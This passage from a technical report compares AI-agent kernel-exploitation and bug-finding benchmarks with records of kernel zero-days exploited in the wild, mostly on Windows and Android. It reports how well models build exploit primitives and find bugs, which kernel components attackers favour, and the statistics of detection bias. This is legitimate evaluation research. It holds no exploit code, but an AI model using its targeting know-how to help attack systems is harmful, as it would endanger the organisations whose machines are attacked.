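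Google and Rapid7 each counted 25 bugs, but not necessarily the same ones. Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review* lists 24 because it covers only the regular monthly releases. If Google's and Rapid7's lists are the same or nearly so, Windows kernel bugs made up about 18% of all the zero-days in Google's review.

Windows zero-days also make up most of the desktop cases. Charrier and colleagues put 39 of the 90 zero-days in operating systems, 15 of them mobile, leaving 24 on desktop systems. In earlier years, almost all desktop zero-days seem to have been in Windows. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* gives 13 Windows zero-days for 2022, 16 for 2023 and 22 for 2024. Subtracting the mobile cases from Google's operating-system totals for 2023 and 2024 also leaves 16 and 22. The exact match may be partly luck, since Google later revised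 its totals, but it suggests that few desktop zero-days were in macOS or Linux.

Some of the 16 kernel bugs don't fit the usual case, in which the attacker already runs code on the machine. According to Rapid7, most of the March bugs require someone to open a malicious disk image or plug in a malicious USB stick. Excluding the four file-system bugs leaves 12 as a reference for benchmarks in which the agent starts as an ordinary user.

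### The components attackers return to

Three Windows components recur in these records. All three run in the kernel and take requests from ordinary programs.

Win32k is the part of the Windows graphical interface that runs in the kernel. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) count 24,142 functions in Win32k, more than two-thirds as many as in the core kernel.

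CLFS provides log files that Windows and applications use to keep data consistent. Rapid7 explains that it dates from a time when such code ran much faster inside the kernel, and that Windows Update still depends on a feature built on it. CLFS has 1,626 functions, making it a small fraction of the size of win32k, but The Hacker News (2025) describes two bugs patched in May 2025 as the seventh and eighth CLFS privilege-escalation flaws exploited since 2022.

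The Windows socket driver, afd.sys, connects programs to the network code. Every local process has to be able to reach it, because even a sandboxed browser tab makes network requests. It is attractive to attackers for the same reason as Binder or a graphics driver on Android. The Hacker News counts three exploited bugs in it in the year to May 2025.

Win32k seems to have become less important since 2019, while the other two have gained importance. Of the nine Windows kernel bugs with RCAs, six date from January 2022 or earlier, and three of those six are in win32k. Two of the three later bugs are in CLFS, and the third is in a video-streaming driver. In the 2025 tally, one of the 16 bugs is in win32k. That bug may not affect current systems, because Microsoft issued no patch for it on Windows 11 or on Windows Server 2019 and later. Rapid7 suggests the bug may not exist there because Microsoft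 is gradually rewriting parts of the kernel in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

The RCAs alone would show this shift poorly, because they cover two of the eight exploited CLFS bugs and none of the three in afd.sys. A reference distribution for Windows therefore has to start from Microsoft's advisories.

Some attackers get high privileges without exploiting a kernel bug. From 2023 to 2025, attackers exploited one privilege-escalation bug a year in the Desktop Window Manager, which composes the picture on the screen and runs outside the kernel.

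### Ransomware groups among the users

The recorded Android exploits come largely from spyware companies. Windows kernel zero-days are used by a wider range of attackers, including criminals who break into company networks and then need full control of a machine.

The clearest case is CVE-2025-29824, a CLFS bug that Microsoft patched in April 2025. CyberScoop (2025) reports that Microsoft attributed the attacks to a ransomware group it calls Storm-2460. The targets were IT and real-estate organisations in the United States, the financial sector in Venezuela, a Spanish software company and retailers in Saudi Arabia. According to The Hacker News, Symantec found that attackers linked to a different ransomware family, Play, had also used the bug as a zero-day. At least two criminal operations seem to have had an exploit for this kernel bug before Microsoft patched it.

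Tenable links the win32k bug from March 2025 to ransomware too. The attackers used it with PipeMagic, a backdoor that also appears in Storm-2460's attacks. Rapid7 says North Korea's Lazarus group is known to use afd.sys exploits, but it does not attribute the February 2025 afd.sys bug to anyone.

Charrier and colleagues attributed nine zero-days from 2025 to groups that were probably or certainly after money. Two of them were reportedly used in operations that ended in ransomware. Ransomware gangs also use kernel bugs after a patch is out, and a count of zero-days misses those attacks. So a high score on Linux tasks is only indirect evidence about taking over Windows machines inside a company, which is one of the more common criminal uses of kernel exploits.

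### Why benchmarks began with Linux

If builders had followed the attack records, Windows would have been an obvious early choice. They had practical reasons to start with Linux instead.

The first is source code. For each Linux bug in KEX-bench, Jang and colleagues compile a vulnerable kernel with the features the bug needs. They can also compile in a detector that reports memory errors, and the agent can search the source. Microsoft ships its kernel only as binaries, so on the Windows tasks the agent has to decompile the vulnerable and patched versions of a driver, which turns the machine code back into something close to source, and then compare them.

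Public exploits also help benchmark builders. Wang and colleagues could draw on kernelCTF and syzbot for ExploitGym's kernel tasks. At least 16 of KEX-bench's 20 Linux bugs have consistently formatted exploits in a Google research repository. A builder can also use such an exploit to test the benchmark's success check.

Resetting the target is also easier on Linux. Exploit attempts may crash the machine dozens of times during a kernel task, and each attempt needs a clean start. ExploitGym gives every connection its own Linux virtual machine. For Windows, Jang and colleagues run two virtual machines per task, one with the vulnerable kernel and one with a debugger that monitors it, and they keep a disk snapshot for each bug.

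Licensing also makes Windows results harder for other researchers to repeat. Anyone may copy and share a Linux image, but Jang and colleagues can't redistribute the Windows images and binaries used in their tasks. Instead, they publish scripts that authorised users can run to build their own, so two teams could end up with slightly different targets.

Even with Linux's advantages, building benchmark tasks takes skilled work. Jang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 complete exploits for the 16 bugs from Google's repository and asked it to turn them into tasks with automatic success checks. It reproduced 9 of the 20 tasks that people had built from the same material. It also produced seven working tasks that they hadn't chosen. Agents may therefore help expand a benchmark, but they could not yet replace its builders.

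None of these reasons has anything to do with how often attackers target each platform.

### KEX-bench's Windows tasks

KEX-bench was the first of the benchmarks compared here to include Windows exploitation. It has 20 Linux bugs and 20 Windows bugs, but the two sets differ in much more than the operating system.

| | Linux tasks | Windows tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 25 | 20 |
| Required primitive | Leak the kernel's address, control the next instruction, or read or write monitored heap memory | Write a chosen value to a chosen kernel address |
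| Code available to the agent | Source | Binaries and a decompiler |
| Virtual machines | One | Two |
| Limit on tool calls | 200 | 300 |

Jang and colleagues chose an arbitrary write as the single Windows primitive because established ways of gaining full privileges on Windows need only that. The attacker can get the necessary kernel addresses from Windows itself, without a separate leak. The checker picks a new address and a new 64-bit value for each task, so an agent that had memorised a published exploit would still have to adapt it. A debugger then checks whether the agent wrote exactly that value to that address.

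The agents always get a description of the bug and its patch. In the easier of two conditions, they also get a sample program as a starting point for reaching the bug. The best of the 11 combinations of agent and model was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Result for the best combination | Linux (25 tasks) | Windows (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed crash, no sample program | 21 (84%) | 5 (25%) |
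| Primitive, no sample program | 14 (56%) | 1 (5%) |
| Primitive, with sample program | 23 (92%) | 8 (40%) |

On Windows, the agents mostly failed before they had anything to exploit. Without a sample program, Opus 4.6 crashed only a quarter of the Windows targets and succeeded once. With one, it succeeded eight times. The other combinations did no better. Without a sample program, all 11 combinations together succeeded in three of 220 attempts at the Windows tasks, on two of the bugs.

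Jang and colleagues say that the gap between 56% on Linux and 5% on Windows is not evidence that Windows resists AI agents better, because they did not vary the operating system separately from everything else. The arbitrary write occurs only on Windows and the other four primitives only on Linux, so the difference in primitives could explain the gap. So could the lack of source code, the two-machine setup, the tools, the checker or the limit on calls. Separating these causes would require matched tasks, such as arbitrary writes on Linux, or Linux tasks in which the agent sees only the compiled kernel.

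Some of those differences also matter in real attacks. An attacker studying a Windows patch normally lacks the source code too, so a benchmark that supplied it would make the task unrealistically easy. The Windows score is therefore a reasonable but rough measure of how these agents handled closed-source kernel bugs in this setup. It can't show whether they would have done equally badly on a closed-source Linux driver.

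More attempts helped far less on Windows. Jang and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 five more times on every task, with sample programs.

| Five runs of GPT-5.4 with sample programs | Linux (25 tasks) | Windows (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average solved per run | 10.2 (41%) | 4.8 (24%) |
| Solved at least once | 21 (84%) | 7 (35%) |

An attacker can retry, so the second row better reflects what a patient attacker could get from the model. Retrying doubled the Linux result, but the model still failed most Windows tasks. The Windows runs used revised instructions, which is another reason not to compare the columns too closely. In a further test, the same model could make up to 600 calls on five Windows tasks it had failed, with new instructions to persist. It solved one, on call 317.

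### Which of the bugs attackers had used

KEX-bench's Windows half matches the records of zero-days exploited in the wild more closely than its Linux half does. A provisional check suggests that nine of the 20 Windows bugs were zero-days, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Status | Windows bugs in KEX-bench |
|---|---|
| Confirmed zero-days (5) | CVE-2022-21882 (win32k), CVE-2023-28252 and CVE-2025-29824 (CLFS), CVE-2023-36802 (streaming driver), CVE-2025-21333 (Hyper-V) |
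| Known to be exploited, probably as a zero-day (1) | CVE-2024-38193 (afd.sys) |
| Provisional, to be checked against Microsoft's advisories (3) | CVE-2021-40449 (win32k), CVE-2022-37969 (CLFS), CVE-2024-21338 (appid.sys) |
| Known to be exploited, probably as N-days (2) | CVE-2024-30088 (core kernel), CVE-2024-35250 (streaming driver) |

Stone's list includes three of the confirmed zero-days: CVE-2022-21882, CVE-2023-28252 and CVE-2023-36802. Rapid7 (2025) confirms the Hyper-V bug, one of three that Microsoft patched in January 2025, and the CLFS bug from that April.

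The evidence for the other exploited cases comes from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A listing there is good evidence that attackers used a bug, but not that they used it before the patch. SDxCentral lists the afd.sys bug among six additions to the catalogue. GCVE, a vulnerability database, dates the entry for CVE-2024-30088 to October 2024 and marks the bug as used in ransomware campaigns. Petri's *Critical Windows Kernel Flaw Could Let Hackers Gain System Privileges* reports that a research team found CVE-2024-35250, Microsoft patched it in June 2024, and CISA added it to the catalogue later, which suggests that it was an N-day.

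None of the 20 Linux bugs in KEX-bench matches any of the Linux and Android kernel attacks considered earlier, either the 11 with RCAs or the 14 others. As far as these records show, every zero-day in the benchmark is therefore a Windows bug. Attackers may have used some of the Linux bugs as N-days.

The Windows tasks also match better by component. Nine of the 20 benchmark bugs (45%) are in win32k, CLFS or afd.sys, compared with 6 of the 16 kernel zero-days from 2025 (38%). If each component is counted separately, with the streaming drivers grouped together, the total variation distance between the two sets is about 0.48, compared with 1 for KEX-bench's Linux bugs and the RCAs. The main mismatches on Windows are the streaming drivers, which have six benchmark bugs and no zero-days in the 2025 tally, and the file-system drivers, which have four zero-days and no benchmark bugs. Two bugs, one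 in Hyper-V and one in CLFS, are in both sets.

Jang and colleagues do not present their Windows selection as a sample of attacks, so the resemblance may only reflect what was available. Researchers tend to publish analyses and sample exploits for Windows bugs that attackers have used, which makes those bugs easier to turn into tasks. Builders of Linux tasks can use kernelCTF instead.

The overlap provides a more direct test than comparing categories, because it shows how agents do on bugs that attackers exploited. Without a sample program, no combination solved any of the nine. The three successes were on CVE-2023-29360 and CVE-2024-26229, which are not among the nine. Four of the five tasks in the 600-call experiment are among the nine, including the only one solved, CVE-2024-21338. On this evidence, early-2026 models were much weaker on real Windows zero-days than their Linux scores might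 suggest.

That result is a lower bound for current systems, since newer models have replaced those tested. The attackers' task was also harder in one respect, because they, or whoever sold them the exploit, had to find the bug without a patch to work from.

### DeepBinary and the search for unknown bugs

DeepBinary, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, tests that earlier step. The agent receives one Windows kernel component, a disassembler and a debugger, with no hint of where a bug might be. It must find as many bugs as it can and, for each one, submit a program that crashes the kernel and explain the cause. The 12 targets include win32k, CLFS, afd.sys, NTFS and the core kernel.

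Grading is difficult because no answer key exists. An automated judge reruns each crash program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. It then uses a language model, GPT-6 Sol, to check the explanation against the crash records, merge reports that one small fix would resolve, and estimate the severity. GPT-6 Sol is also one of the models under test, so the grading could be biased in its favour. In trials, the judge rejected all 30 reports that researchers had given a false explanation, and people reviewed and corrected its verdicts in the main experiment.

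Seven models each spent three million output tokens on every target. The table counts a bug once for each model that found it.

| Model | Unique bugs | Token cost per bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $23 |

The agents worked on a Windows version from December 2025. Kim and colleagues then reran the crash programs on the September 2026 version. After merging duplicates and adding results from further runs with GPT-6 Sol, they counted 146 distinct defects that still crashed the newer version. They call these "0-days" because Microsoft had not fixed them, but nobody has shown that attackers used them.

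Most of the 146 would be of limited use to an attacker. By the judge's estimate, 82 only crash the machine and 43 could reveal information. The other 21 (14%) could plausibly lead to running code or gaining privileges. In the main comparison, the models reported 64 findings in those two most serious categories, but only ten still worked after nine months of Microsoft's patches.

DeepBinary does not test whether the agent can exploit a bug, even a serious one. Multiplying its scores by KEX-bench's would not show how often an agent could both find and exploit a bug, because the two benchmarks use different bugs and models. The bugs that are easiest to find may also not be the easiest to exploit.

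The agents also found bugs in different places from the ones attackers used.

| Component | Exploited in 2025 (16) | Agents' findings (248) |
|---|---|---|
| File-system and storage code (NTFS, FastFAT, ReFS, Storage Spaces) | 4 (25%) | 186 (75%) |
| Win32k, CLFS and afd.sys | 6 (38%) | 25 (10%) |
| Other | 6 (38%) | 37 (15%) |

FastFAT was not one of DeepBinary's targets. DeepBinary's instructions partly explain the pattern, because the agents had to report every crash they could find, and code that reads disk images crashes readily when the image is malformed. GPT-6 Sol caused 7.4 crashes per 100 experiments in NTFS, ReFS and Storage Spaces, compared with 0.8 elsewhere. An attacker who already runs code on a machine has more use for a bug in CLFS or afd.sys than for one that depends on mounting a disk image. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that telling the agents to look for severe bugs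 could change the number and severity of their findings.

The models may be weak at finding bugs in win32k. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft fixed 48 win32k vulnerabilities that were present in the version the agents examined, and the same number in NTFS. The seven models together reported six findings in win32k and 51 in NTFS. Across all targets, their findings matched 58 of 228 such fixes, about a quarter. The list of fixes doesn't include every bug in the targets, but it shows that the models missed many that someone else found within months.

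DeepBinary also offers evidence on whether Windows is hard for agents because it is closed source, a question KEX-bench left open. When Kim and colleagues removed the symbol files, which name a program's functions and data, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer bugs than it did on average with them. Without the disassembler's tools, it found 67% fewer. So understanding the binary is part of the difficulty, and the choice of tools can change a score considerably. But an agent that finds more than a hundred bugs without a hint can clearly work with closed-source kernel code. KEX-bench's published results include no model of that generation, so a rerun with one might well narrow the gap between Windows and Linux.

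According to Kim and colleagues, several AI developers, including OpenAI with GPT-6.2, already use DeepBinary to evaluate their newest models. Windows is therefore becoming part of routine testing of models' ability to find bugs.

### What is still missing for Apple and Android

None of the benchmarks compared here include tasks on Apple's kernels, although five of the 25 kernel bugs with RCAs are in those kernels. Three of the five are in drivers, including one for video decoding, and two are in the core of the kernel. Other exploited Apple bugs have no RCA. For example, a copy of the tracking sheet's 2022 rows on ccinfo.nl lists CVE-2022-22587, a memory-corruption bug in Apple's display driver, without an analysis.

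Extending the Windows approach to Apple would take considerable engineering. Kim and colleagues note that moving DeepBinary to another kernel requires a new virtual-machine image, debugger connection, and severity scale. The driver bugs would also require either a virtual machine that reproduces the relevant hardware or real devices that researchers can reset after each crash.

The gap is narrower on Android, but it includes the drivers for Adreno and Mali graphics chips, which account for ten of the 21 Android kernel bugs tallied earlier. MobileCybench, a benchmark in Kim and colleagues' survey, tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in Android and turned up 23 new ones, but it does not cover the kernel. Shehada and Qian's study shows that a virtual Android device is enough for some realistic kernel tasks, but it is limited to mainline Linux code. Tasks for the Adreno and Mali drivers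 would need the chips themselves or a faithful simulation of them.

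## Detection bias and small samples

The comparison with real attacks rests on 11 analysed Linux and Android kernel bugs and up to 14 others, all of which attackers had tried to keep secret. Chance, or the way exploits come to light, could explain some of the differences from the benchmarks. The gap in networking code holds up fairly well against both explanations on phones, but not on Linux servers. The match in bug classes is also weaker than it looks.

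### What chance alone could produce

None of the 11 bugs with root-cause analyses (RCAs) is in netfilter or traffic control, compared with 12 of the 20 Linux bugs that Jang and colleagues chose for KEX-bench. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if a bug's component were unrelated to which collection it was in.

Pooling the two collections gives 31 bugs, and there are 141,120,525 ways to choose which 12 of them are the netfilter and traffic-control bugs. All 12 fall in KEX-bench in 125,970 of those ways, a probability of 0.0009. A two-sided test also counts outcomes at the other extreme that are no more likely than this one, which here means nine or more of the 12 bugs are among the RCAs. Those outcomes add 64,810 ways. The two-sided probability is 190,780 / 141,120,525, or 0.0014, so random sampling would rarely produce a gap this large.

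Attackers may still use such bugs fairly often. If the true share is *t*, the chance that 11 random cases include none is (1 − *t*)^11. That chance falls to 5% when *t* is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or 23.8%, so at 95% confidence the true share could be as high as about 24%.

The table gives the same calculations for two other features. The intervals are exact 95% intervals, except in the first row, which has the one-sided bound.

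| Feature | RCAs (11) | Plausible true share | KEX-bench (20) | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netfilter or traffic control | 0 | 0–24% | 12 (60%) | 0.001 |
| Vendor code | 8 (73%) | 39–94% | 0 | 0.00002 |
| Use-after-free, double free or reference-count error | 7 (64%) | 31–89% | 10 (50%) | 0.71 |

The last row shows why the match in bug classes is weak evidence. The p-value of 0.71 gives no sign of a difference, but the true share among attacks could be anywhere from 31% to 89%. Eleven cases are far too few to confirm a close match, though they are enough to reveal a very large gap.

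### Neither collection is a random sample

These calculations treat both collections as random samples, but neither is. Jang and colleagues built their tasks by hand, and each one needed a vulnerable kernel they could reproduce, a suitable primitive and an automatic check for it. Project Zero's analysts chose cases that were recent or familiar to them. The p-values therefore measure how surprising the gaps would be under random sampling, and don't account for how the selection itself could have caused those gaps.

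Exactly 60% of the bugs in KEX-bench are in netfilter and traffic control, so one could argue that this share doesn't need to be estimated. If attacks had the same share, the chance of finding none in 11 random cases would be 0.4^11, or about 0.00004. That is much smaller than the figure from Fisher's test, but it is still valid only if the RCAs are a random sample of attacks.

The bugs are not independent either. CVE-2023-4206 and CVE-2023-4207 in KEX-bench are both use-after-frees in traffic control, and two of the RCAs cover Adreno bugs that became public together. Google found that 17 of all 41 zero-days from 2022 were variants of already reported bugs, and eight of those were variants of bugs that attackers had exploited in the previous two years. Related bugs provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the 11 RCAs provided only as much information as eight independent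 cases, the upper bound for netfilter and traffic control would rise from 24% to 31%.

Choosing a category after looking at the data is also risky. If traffic control has its own row, the component comparison has seven groups, which can be divided in two in 63 ways. Someone who tried them all would probably find a gap that looked significant. A strict correction multiplies the p-value by 63, which raises the result for netfilter and traffic control to 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This correction is probably too strict here, because the divisions overlap and kernelCTF was already known to favour networking code. The corrected p-value for vendor code is about 0.001, still well below the threshold, but a test adds little there because the builders drew on public bugs in mainline Linux.

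### A model of what enters the record

More cases would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they would not correct the bias if some exploits are much more likely to be recorded than others. An exploit that attackers use reaches the list of RCAs only if someone catches it, recognises it as a zero-day, discloses it and analyses it. Let *d* be the probability that an exploit of a given kind passes all four steps. It is the product of the probabilities of passing each step, given that the exploit has passed the earlier ones.

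If component *k* accounts for a true share *t*ₖ of the exploits that attackers use, its expected share of the record is

*t*ₖ*d*ₖ / (*t*₁*d*₁ + *t*₂*d*₂ + … ),

where the sum covers all components. When *d* is the same for every component, it cancels out and the record shows the true shares, even if most exploits go undetected. Only differences in *d* distort them.

With two groups, the formula can be turned round to show how strong a bias would have to be. Let *t* be the true share of netfilter and traffic control, *o* their observed share, and *R* the number of times more likely other exploits are to be recorded. Then

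*R* = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *o*) / *o*].

Suppose netfilter and traffic control bugs make up the same share of attackers' exploits as they do of KEX-bench, so *t* is 60%. None of the 11 recorded cases involves these bugs, but that result is consistent with an underlying share of up to 23.8%. Using 23.8% for *o* gives 1.5 × 3.19, or about 4.8, which means the record would have to capture other exploits about 4.8 times as often as networking ones. For example, if 60 of 100 exploits were in netfilter or traffic control, and the record captured six of those 60 and about 19 of the other 40, the networking group would make up 24% of the record. With any smaller bias, a true share of 60% would give less than a 5% chance of finding none in 11 cases.

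The effects of the four filters multiply, so together they could produce a ratio as large as 4.8 if each made other exploits about one and a half times as likely to pass.

### Who catches exploits

When Project Zero released the tracking sheet in 2019, it warned that the sheet lists only exploits that were detected, which are failures for the attacker. The team therefore advised against drawing broad conclusions about attackers' behaviour from the data. It also advised against comparing platforms directly, because detection rates probably differ a lot between them.

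Stone's reviews and the review of 2025 by Charrier and colleagues give an idea of how uneven the coverage is.

| Platform | Who can look for exploits | Recorded zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Microsoft and many outside security companies | 11 in Microsoft products in 2019 |
| Android and iOS | Mostly the vendors; outsiders have little access | 3 in 2019 |
| Linux, counted separately from Android | Fewer detection tools than on Windows | 1 from mid-2014 to 2021 |
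| Edge devices such as routers and firewalls | Most cannot run the usual monitoring software | 14 in 2025, probably an undercount |

In the review of 2019, Stone argued that these figures don't show that attackers exploit Windows eleven times as often as Android. Exploit brokers were paying at least twice as much for phone exploits as for desktop ones, so somebody was clearly developing them. Security companies have built detection tools for Windows for longer than for any other platform. On phones, the restrictions that keep apps apart also make it hard for outsiders to install anything that could detect an attack. The share of RCAs for each platform is therefore a poor guide to how kernel attacks are divided among platforms.

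A few people can shape the whole record. Stone credits one Google researcher, Clément Lecigne, with seven of the zero-days of 2019 and Kaspersky with four, together more than half of the year's total. The concentration is even greater for win32k, part of the Windows kernel, where Kaspersky found three of that year's six exploited bugs and Lecigne found one. If both had been looking at something else, win32k might have seemed a minor target.

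Coverage has since broadened. According to Stone's review of 2021, the number of separate reporters rose from 10 in 2020 to 20 in 2021. The number of zero-days that vendors found in their own products rose from 5 to 17, and Google and Microsoft found all 17. These vendors see more of what happens on their own products than anyone else does, so the record now depends heavily on where they look.

Attackers can also make their exploits harder to detect. Google explains that a victim can notice a link they have to click, and researchers can visit the server it leads to. A zero-click exploit goes straight to the target, often leaves no visible sign and exists only briefly. Nobody publicly disclosed a zero-click zero-day from 2022, although Google knew that several attackers were using such chains. Charrier and colleagues think surveillance vendors have also become better at hiding their work,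 which may explain part of the fall in recorded browser exploits. If nobody detects a chain, the kernel exploit at the end of it is also missing from the records.

The lack of recorded kernel exploits on edge devices may partly reflect a real absence of them. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack chain against a SonicWall remote-access appliance in which the attackers gained full administrator rights through a flaw in a management service, without a kernel bug. But this is a single case, and defenders have the least visibility into this kind of device.

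Comparing two lists of zero-days can reliably show how many are missing only if the lists are independent. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, compared the tracking sheet's 380 entries with a list kept by the company Cybersecurity Help and found 354 of them (93%) in both. Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next. Applied to these lists, their method would suggest that the second list includes about 93% of all zero-days. But both lists draw on public disclosures, so they aren't independent. An exploit that nobody detected is missing from both, and the overlap mostly shows that the lists follow the same announcements.

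### From a caught exploit to a published analysis

Someone who catches an exploit may not recognise it as a zero-day, or may not say so. Stone had heard of people reporting exploited bugs to vendors as if they were ordinary ones. The vendor patches such a bug, but it is not recorded as a zero-day exploited in the wild.

By the end of 2021, attackers were known to have used three mainline Linux bugs against Android, and Linux developers had known about all three before the attacks were discovered. For CVE-2021-0920, the Unix-socket bug, developers discussed it and wrote a patch in 2016 but never submitted the patch. These three bugs were included in the sheet, but others may have been dismissed as N-days because a fix already existed. This filter could exclude mainline bugs, such as those in netfilter, more often than bugs in vendor drivers.

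Disclosure has changed more than any other step since 2020. The recorded total for Apple and Android products rose from three in 2020 to 20 in 2021. Without the labels that Apple and Android introduced for exploited bugs, the 2021 total would probably have been eight. The labels matter especially for graphics drivers, because in 2021 Android's bulletins marked the exploited Qualcomm and Arm bugs but the companies' own advisories did not.

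Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have been legally required to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in products sold in the EU. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to ENISA and to national response teams, which can delay sharing them in exceptional circumstances. The reports may not add to the public record, but if they prompt vendors to label more bugs as exploited, the counts from late 2026 onwards could rise without any increase in attacks.

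Some flaws never get a CVE number, which makes them hard to include in any comparison. Help Net Security reports that, according to Google's threat intelligence group (GTIG), cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI without requesting a CVE number.

The last filter is analysis, which Stone began doing systematically only in late 2019. If anything, the analysts favoured mainline code. Of the seven Android bugs from 2021, they covered both of the bugs in mainline code but only one of the five in graphics drivers. This may be chance, since a random choice of three of the seven would include both mainline bugs one time in seven.

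### Whether the networking gap survives

A detection bias of 4.8 to 1 against netfilter and traffic control seems unlikely on phones. A kernel exploit is usually the last link in a chain, so whether someone catches it depends largely on how the chain reaches the phone, which has little to do with the kernel component. Mainline bugs may be less likely to be recognised, but they seem to have been more likely to be analysed, at least in 2021. Ordinary Android apps also largely lack the privileges to reach netfilter and traffic control code, which is a reason to expect few exploits there whatever the detection rates.

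Detection can favor some components over others on the same phone. For example, defenders noticed the Qualcomm signal-processor exploit only because it crashed phones. But this bias affects the split between graphics drivers and other vendor code more than it affects the absence of netfilter from the records.

The record provides almost no evidence about Linux servers. Even if the tracking sheet's one Linux zero-day was outside netfilter and traffic control, the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of 95% for their true share. The phone cases cannot substitute for server data, because unprivileged users can reach different code on the two platforms and different people are looking for attacks.

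Stone suspects that memory corruption is overrepresented among recorded zero-days because it is easier to spot. A use-after-free looks much the same as it did ten years ago, while each logic flaw is specific to the design it breaks. Nine of the 11 RCAs (82%) concern memory-safety errors, counting the integer overflow. If such errors were twice as likely as others to be recorded, their true share would be 69%, and if they were five times as likely, it would be 47%. Every Linux bug in KEX-bench is a memory-safety error, so correcting for this bias would make the benchmark look less representative.

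### Why changes from year to year say little

Charrier and colleagues count 17 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2023, nine in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The fall and rise could be due to chance. If the true rate had been constant at about 14 a year, the counts would vary at least this much around 28% of the time. That calculation assumes that the bugs turn up independently, but in practice they come in chains, which makes large swings even more likely.

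How much of each exploit chain researchers recover could explain much of the year-to-year change in the count. Suppose attackers use five three-bug chains in each of two years. If researchers usually find two bugs per chain in the first year and all three in the second, the count rises from about ten to 15 even though the attacks are the same. Charrier and colleagues attribute the rise in 2025 to longer chains and fuller recovery of them. Both would tend to raise the number of recorded kernel bugs, because the kernel exploit usually comes late in a chain and is easy to miss when researchers recover only the beginning.

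Kernel counts are even smaller, because the mobile figures include bugs outside the kernel. The sheet lists one Android kernel case from all the years before 2021 and seven from 2021. Five of those seven came from anonymous reporters and would probably have stayed unknown without Android's new labels. Stone concluded that better detection and disclosure were the main reason for the overall rise in 2021.

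Google also points out that a count can rise or fall for either good or bad reasons. It may rise because vendors fix bugs faster and attackers need replacements, or because bugs have become easier to find. It may fall because bugs are scarce, or because defenders take longer to notice the attacks. Collisions also lower the count, because two attackers who use the same vulnerability add only one entry to the record.

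Different records can give different sizes for the same change. The opening tab of the tracking sheet is dated April 2023, but Jibunoh and colleagues found many later entries when they sorted the sheet by patch date.

| Year | Tracking sheet | GTIG's latest total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 56 | 100 |
| 2024 | 32 | 78 |
| 2025 | 40 | 90 |

From 2023 to 2024, the total fell by 43% in the sheet but by only 22% in GTIG's count, which covers more business products. Researchers can also use the sheet's later entries to extend a case-by-case comparison beyond 2022 more easily than the date on the opening tab suggests, although few of the newer cases have a root cause analysis.

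The sheet also supports the view that a change in the mix of products explains the apparent fall in memory corruption's share since 2019. Memory corruption accounts for 30 of the sheet's 40 entries for 2025, or 75%, so it is still common in the products that the sheet has always tracked.

### How to report the comparison

Pooling several years is better than comparing single ones, provided that the disclosure rules stayed roughly the same. For Android, 2021 is a sensible starting point because of the labels, and September 2026 may be a sensible end point. The benefit grows slowly as cases are added. Adding the ten kernel cases without an RCA to the 11 that have one lowers the upper bound for netfilter and traffic control from 24% to 13%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 cases in total, with none in those components, which means nine or ten more years at the recent rate of about four recorded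 Android kernel cases a year.

Every share should come with its numerator, denominator and interval. "Eight of 11, 39–94%" is less striking than "73%", but it prevents readers from treating 73% as an exact target for a benchmark. The interval covers only chance, not detection bias, so a table of detection ratios should accompany it. The table below lists possible true shares for netfilter and traffic control. For each one, it shows how many times more likely other exploits would have to be to enter the record than exploits of these two subsystems for that share to remain plausible.

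| True share | With 11 cases | With 21 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No bias needed | 1.6 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 26.1 |

Readers can then judge which ratios are believable. The 11 RCAs are compatible with a true netfilter share of 20% if there is no detection bias, and with 40% if other exploits are about twice as likely to be recorded. They make KEX-bench's 60% look too high for phones, but they do not justify leaving netfilter out of a benchmark.

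Tables of exploited zero-days should list unknown cases in a separate row. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that GTIG could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, 18 of them to surveillance vendors. Vendors therefore account for 43% of the attributed cases, but their share of all 90 could be anywhere from 20% to 73%. Similarly, if an advisory identifies the exploited component only as "the kernel", the bug belongs under "component unknown", and the shares for netfilter, graphics drivers and other components should be ranges that allow for these unknown cases.

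## Reading a benchmark score against the reference data

A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of tasks as well as on the agent. A reader can use a reference distribution to recalculate the score for a different mix. For kernel zero-days, this gives a very wide range of possible scores, because more than half of the analysed cases are in code that none of the benchmarks test.

### Reweighting a score

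A reader can reweight a benchmark score to match the reference data, much as pollsters often reweight a sample that contains too many older people. Pollsters calculate the result for each age group, then average the groups according to their shares of the population. For a benchmark, the groups, which statisticians call strata, can be platforms, components or any other category that appears in both the benchmark and the reference data. The reader multiplies the success rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of the reference data and adds up the products, which is the same sum as for coverage.

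KEX-bench's Linux tasks and kernelCTF make a good first example because they cover much the same parts of the kernel. Jang and colleagues publish the outcome of every task, so readers can calculate a success rate for each component. The rates below are for their best combination of agent and model, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, when it was not given a program that triggers the bug. The kernelCTF shares come from the 100 bugs in K-Repro.

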